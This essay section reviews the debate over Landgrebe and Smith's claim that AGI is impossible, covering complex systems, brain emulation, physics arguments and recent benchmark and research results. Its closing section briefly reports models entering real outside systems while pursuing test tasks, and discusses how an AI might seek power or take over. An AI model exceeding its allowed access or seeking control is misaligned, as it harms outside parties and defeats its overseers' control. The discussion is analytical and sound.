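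The two sides also disagree about a textbook, *Introduction to the Theory of Complex Systems* (2018) by Stefan Thurner, Peter Klimek and Rudolf Hanel. Landgrebe and Smith cite it for the view that complex systems do not allow the kind of prediction that technology can rely on. Rapaport quotes other passages, in which Thurner and colleagues reject the idea that nobody will ever understand complex systems and state that "complex systems are algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith reply that "algorithmic" in that passage means the opposite of "analytic", and refers to processes that run in nature, not to programs that run on computers. They say that these processes follow laws, but that people cannot work out what those laws are.

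They may be right about the word, and Rapaport would be wrong to infer from it alone that a computer can run a model of any complex system. But their reply does not answer the other half of the quotation, where Thurner and colleagues reject the view that people will never understand complex systems. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that people cannot discover the laws.

### What a program can represent

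The book also contains a short argument that seems to avoid the problem of unknown methods. Every program is a combination of a few basic operations, so it is a logic system, as is the computer that runs it. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that a program can only be a model of a logic system, even when people use it to approximate a complex system.

Simon objects that this confuses what a model is with what it represents. A scale model of a ship shares physical properties with the ship, but a mathematical model need not resemble its subject in that way. A program that calculates how heat spreads does not have to get hot. Likewise, a program could be a logic system and still represent something that is not a logic system.

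Simon's example of complexity inside a computer is the game of life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. The rules are simple, but in general one has to run the game to see what a starting pattern will do. Simon considers whether Landgrebe and Smith could require an adequate model to predict a system without simulating it in full. Complex systems might then have no adequate models, but some of them could be programs, which the book's argument has to rule out.

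Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, goes further. He suggests that the game of life arguably has all seven properties if one looks inside the simulation, and that neural networks have many of them during training. For instance, their parameters evolve, and they can get stuck in one region of the possible settings, which is a form of non-ergodicity. The game of life seems a poor example of a complex system by the book's standards, since its rules and its range of possible states never change. The book's defenders could fairly say that it is a logic system and only looks complex.

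Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2024 that such programs only mimic some of the output of complex systems. They compared this to Penrose tilings, patterns that never repeat although a simple rule generates them. They said that ChatGPT's output likewise resembles that of a human intelligence to some extent, but that this doesn't make ChatGPT a complex system. This may be true, but it doesn't answer Simon's main point that a program can represent a complex system without being one. The book also defines a model as adequate if it meets its requirements, so a model could be adequate just by mimicking the right outputs well enough.

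### Hurricane forecasts as a test

Weather is a good test of the argument, because Landgrebe and Smith say in their 2019 paper that the global climate system, like the processes in the human brain, eludes mathematical modelling. The atmosphere is chaotic and driven by the sun's energy, but forecasters have modelled parts of its behaviour for decades.

In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith argue that even approximations of complex systems must fail because their results "deviate exponentially from reality". Exponential growth in errors does limit how far ahead a model can predict. If a forecast misplaced a storm by 10 kilometres and the error doubled every day, the error would reach 320 kilometres after five days, when the forecast might still be useful, and would exceed the circumference of the Earth after two weeks. But forecasters keep starting again from new observations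 instead of letting one forecast run for two weeks, and any machine that acts in the world could do the same.

Some newer forecasting models learn from records of past weather. Google DeepMind has built one for hurricanes, and the US National Hurricane Center has worked with the company on it.

Every hurricane is new, so a model of this kind can help forecasters only if what it learned from earlier storms applies to later ones. To the extent that it does, a complex system's past behavior can help predict its future behavior. But storms resemble one another in many ways, so forecasting them is an easier test than handling the novel situations that Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

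Hurricane forecasts do not amount to an adequate model of the whole atmosphere. Simon points out that nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular street at 3 p.m. a month from now, or predict more than a few hours ahead exactly which houses a hurricane will hit. But adequacy depends on the purpose, and a forecast too vague to pick out houses can be good enough for deciding which towns to evacuate. Simon adds that computer models, though imperfect, are arguably the best tools people have for coping with hurricanes.

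Landgrebe and Smith can accept all of this. In the October 2026 essay, they acknowledge that complex systems have computable partial models, such as LLMs, which produce mostly correct syntax, but they deny that anyone can model the total behaviour of such a system. Their case against AGI therefore depends on whether general intelligence requires a model of the whole brain or partial models could be enough.

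## Does it follow that general intelligence cannot be built?

Even if nobody can ever model a whole human brain, that rules out AGI only if building AGI requires such a model. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith make this link a separate premise. They say the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to create "a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system", a program that reproduces what the brain and nervous system do. They also hold that nobody can emulate a system without a model that predicts its behaviour, so they conclude that AGI is impossible.

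The premise does not follow from their definition of AGI, which describes what a machine can do and leaves open how it works. Landgrebe and Smith consider other routes in the book, such as surgically enhancing human brains, and reject them. But the obvious alternative is a computer that gets similar results in a different way from the brain. DeepMind's AlphaGo already does this for the game of Go. In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith agreed that it plays better than people, but denied that it is more intelligent, because it cannot solve new kinds of problem. So the premise depends on whether a machine can solve such problems without imitating a brain.

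Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger case about emulation itself. An anonymous reviewer of their book in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) points out that scientists have mapped every connection between the 302 neurons of a roundworm and still can't model its behaviour. The reviewer adds that brains do much besides produce intelligence, and that nobody knows how much of this an emulation would have to include.

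### Does AGI need a copy of the brain?

Rapaport distinguishes simulating a system from emulating it. A program simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and emulates it if it also goes through the same steps. For example, a program that sorts a list of names by swapping neighbouring names can simulate one that splits the list and merges the parts, but it doesn't emulate it. Rapaport thinks AGI needs only a loose kind of simulation. People differ in ability and there is no standard brain to copy, so a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range.

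An artificial general intelligence would not have to be perfect, either. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have it either, and that what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total, even if some are of new kinds. He compares the book's argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

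Landgrebe and Smith answered in 2024 that they had never required perfection. Their point was that people have no idea how to emulate even a foraging parrot "at any level of exactness". But Rapaport quotes their statement in the book that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI that is to replace humans in complex tasks in natural environments, so his reading had some basis. The denial also doesn't answer his main objection, that AGI doesn't require emulation. If he is right about that, it doesn't matter how exact an emulation could be.

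Rapaport asked what turbulence has to do with cognition. Landgrebe and Smith replied that the blood vessels supplying the neurons are full of turbulence, and that electric currents spread through the brain in a partly turbulent way. This would matter to someone copying a brain. But a computer has no blood, so turbulent blood flow is an obstacle to AGI only if intelligence depends on the details of that flow. The electric currents are a better example, but Landgrebe and Smith would still have to show that nothing else could do what those currents do.

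### Simon's two arguments

Simon's *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* reconstructs two arguments from Landgrebe and Smith's work. Both conclude that brains are not computers, by which Simon means that computation does not explain human-level intelligence. In paraphrase, the Coping Argument goes:

1. Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computer model.
2. People cope.
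3. If brains are computers, people cope if and only if they have adequate and synoptic models of some of these systems, namely those around them.
4. So brains are not computers.

Simon accepts premise 1 for the sake of argument but objects that "cope" has two meanings. It could mean doing as well as someone who had such models and could therefore predict and exploit the weather or the stock market. Premise 2 is false in this sense, because people pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion, and most investors fail to beat the market. If coping only means getting by with rules of thumb, premise 2 is true, but premise 3 loses its support because computers can follow rules of thumb too.

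The Emulation Argument starts from the same premise:

1. Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computer model.
2. Brains are such systems.
3. If brains have no such model, no software can emulate them faithfully enough.
4. If no software can emulate brains faithfully enough, brains are not computers.
5. So brains are not computers.

Here Simon finds the ambiguity in "faithfully enough". A forecaster can simulate a realistic hurricane without being able to say which houses a particular hurricane will hit. If the emulation has to match one particular brain, down to every hard choice its owner will make, it may be impossible. But then premise 4 is false, because nobody can duplicate a particular artificial neural network without knowing its exact parameters either, and it is still a computer program. If the emulation only has to be a representative example of human-level intelligence,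 premise 3 fails, because the difficulty of copying an individual doesn't show that nobody can build another of the same kind.

Simon's analogy is the SP-1200, a drum machine and sampler from the 1980s. It could not reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer, but people made music with it. He argues that a difference from humans doesn't prove computers can't be intelligent, though he doesn't claim the analogy proves that they can.

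In their 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith disowned the Coping Argument, saying that it isn't in their book, partly because humans, unlike other animals, have no particular environmental niche. They agreed with Simon that it is flawed, and then wrote that premises 1 and 3 are both false "for all the reasons presented in our book". Premise 1 is the book's central thesis, so this was presumably a slip. They did not answer Simon's more serious objection to the emulation premise, that copying a particular brain is different from building one of the same general kind.

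### Machines that evolve

Brains arose without anyone modelling them. Schulz and Hastings, in *What is a machine?*, accept that nobody can engineer a complete emulation of the brain, but suggest that people could build artefacts that copy themselves with variations and evolve under natural selection. They think this is improbable and would take a very long time, but an argument that general intelligence is impossible to build has to rule out this route too.

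Landgrebe and Smith replied that people cannot do this. They describe machines as systems that people design for an intended behaviour, with a fixed range of possible states, whereas the range of states open to an organism keeps changing. This may be a reason not to call an artefact's distant descendants "machines", but it doesn't show that they couldn't be intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith conceded in their 2019 paper that an entity with real intentions could evolve to converse, but they deny that a machine could have intentions.

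The objection can also be made without evolution, since people often build things they don't fully understand, as the reader in Astral Codex Ten remarks. Landgrebe and Smith write in their 2024 reply that engineers can meet a set of requirements only with a mathematical model that predicts what the device will do. But they also say there that machines need tests which are "not necessarily mathematical at all", and give the example of tyres, saying that no mathematical model exists of braking by friction. If engineers can show by testing that tyres work, they might be able to do the same for a trained neural network.

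### If a computer can simulate any physical system

Some defenders of AGI argue from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system, a claim now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Ordinary Turing machines could not do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. If the brain is a physical system of this kind, a computer could in principle simulate it.

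In quantum mechanics, the state ψ of an isolated system after time t is

ψ(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) ψ(0)

Here ψ(0) is the initial state, H (the Hamiltonian) represents the system's energy, including the interactions between its parts, and ħ is a constant of nature. Anyone who knew H and ψ(0) for a brain could therefore calculate what the brain would do if it were isolated.

Landgrebe and Smith agree that the mind is physical, but they reject this argument in their October 2026 essay. They point out that the principle is a conjecture and that physics has only very incomplete models of nature. This is a good reason not to treat the principle as proof that AGI is possible, but it isn't evidence that AGI is impossible, since an unproven conjecture may still be true.

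They also argue that nobody could obtain the necessary information, which would include the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. They are surely right that nobody will measure a brain in this way. But they say they don't claim the dynamics of a complex system are "uncomputable once known", and they describe their position as "the in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". This is much weaker than the book's claim that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons alone.

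Landgrebe and Smith's remaining answer is that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one of its possible histories, and would not predict an open environment. But a person also lives through only one history and can't predict the environment either. If a simulated brain received the same kinds of input as a real one and responded equally well, it would satisfy their definition of AGI.

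If the principle is true, it counts against the claim that no computer could reproduce what a brain does. But like the universal approximation theorem, it does not provide a method for building AGI.

### Problems with no answers to memorise

Landgrebe and Smith take their definition of intelligence from the philosopher Max Scheler. An organism behaves intelligently when it responds appropriately to a situation that is new both to it and to its species, and does so suddenly, without trial and error. Their 2026 essay contains a related prediction. Landgrebe and Smith expect that tests which use constantly renewed material, withheld from training, will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (A token is a word or part of a word.)

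Taken literally, the prediction is already false. There are 10²⁰ possible strings of twenty digits, far more than any training data could contain, and a language model can copy out one that it has never seen. The more interesting reading is that machines will fail at new kinds of problem. Landgrebe and Smith think this is obvious from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study of how reasoning models handle increasingly complex problems. But the study tested the models of 2025, and later models may not have the same limits.

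Landgrebe and Smith distrust benchmark scores that seem to contradict their argument. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which top models scored almost 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). The rate for the whole benchmark may differ, because the audit covered only problems the model had trouble with. Some of the faulty tests rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are.

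Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. The audit found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses code that isn't public, leading models scored only about 23% when it came out. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder, so leaks don't explain the whole difference in scores. They also acknowledge that flawed tests do not prove AGI impossible, because a bad test can't show whether an ability is present or absent.

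Open research problems avoid this difficulty because there is no known answer to leak. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported that month. This means that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. The best methods had needed about n^2.37 until October, when OpenAI published a faster one that showed the exponent is at most 9/4. The November paper proved that no method can have a smaller exponent. Many researchers had expected the true exponent to be 2, so a model that repeated the common opinion would have got it wrong. Also in November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

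Forecasting questions have no answers to memorise either, because the events haven't happened yet. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, AFP reported. But Ben Wilson of Metaculus described a separate comparison, on questions from May to August, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots were statistically tied. Landgrebe and Smith consider societies and economies too complex to model, yet the bots forecast them about as well as experts.

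ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can figure out, without instructions, how unfamiliar game-like environments work. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, humans could solve all the environments when it launched in March 2026, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. These scores are weaker evidence of originality than a new proof, since developers can train models on similar puzzles.

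Whether these results meet Scheler's definition depends on how strictly one reads it. He wrote about living organisms, so on the most literal reading no machine could qualify. The open problems were certainly new. "Without trial and error" is harder to satisfy, because AI systems may try many approaches before they find a proof, and ARC-AGI-3 requires players to explore. But human mathematicians also try many approaches that fail. If attempts made in thought count as trial and error, most human discoveries fail the definition too. Otherwise, a proof that a model works out before presenting it can meet the definition.

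So the prediction that machines will fail on new material is wrong, at least for mathematics and some kinds of forecasting. That doesn't show that machines can cope with everything people can. In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith said that no machine could, for example, look after young children in a playground or silence a heckler with a witty reply. A machine's success at proofs is little guide to whether it could look after the children.

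### Will and danger

Landgrebe and Smith claim in their book's title that machines will never rule the world. They argue that ruling the world would require AGI, and also that no AI system could "will" a takeover. In their 2024 reply, they called a will the precondition of seeking power, and said that chimpanzees have one but computers can never have one.

The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland accepts Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI, but argues in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024) that computers may still rule the world, though not literally. People come to treat technological change as inevitable, and they lose skills they no longer practise. In 1995 the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* lost its correct satellite position after an antenna problem. The crew trusted the equipment for more than a day, missed signs that they were off course, and ran aground. Landgrebe and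 Smith agreed that automation can erode skills such as map reading, but said their book was not meant to judge the value of technology.

Simon argues that even if there are limits to how well any computer can cope with the world, some computers might still outperform humans at many tasks involved in gaining power. Humans can't model complex systems perfectly either, yet they have far more power than chimpanzees.

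Landgrebe and Smith's reply that computers lack a will doesn't fully answer this. A machine could seek access or control because it helps with a task it was given, without wanting power for its own sake. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of several incidents describes models that entered real outside systems while pursuing test tasks.

The reader in Astral Codex Ten suggests that if people can build intelligent systems without being able to predict them, the book's arguments about complexity may show that it is impossible to formally guarantee such systems are safe, which is not the conclusion Landgrebe and Smith intended.
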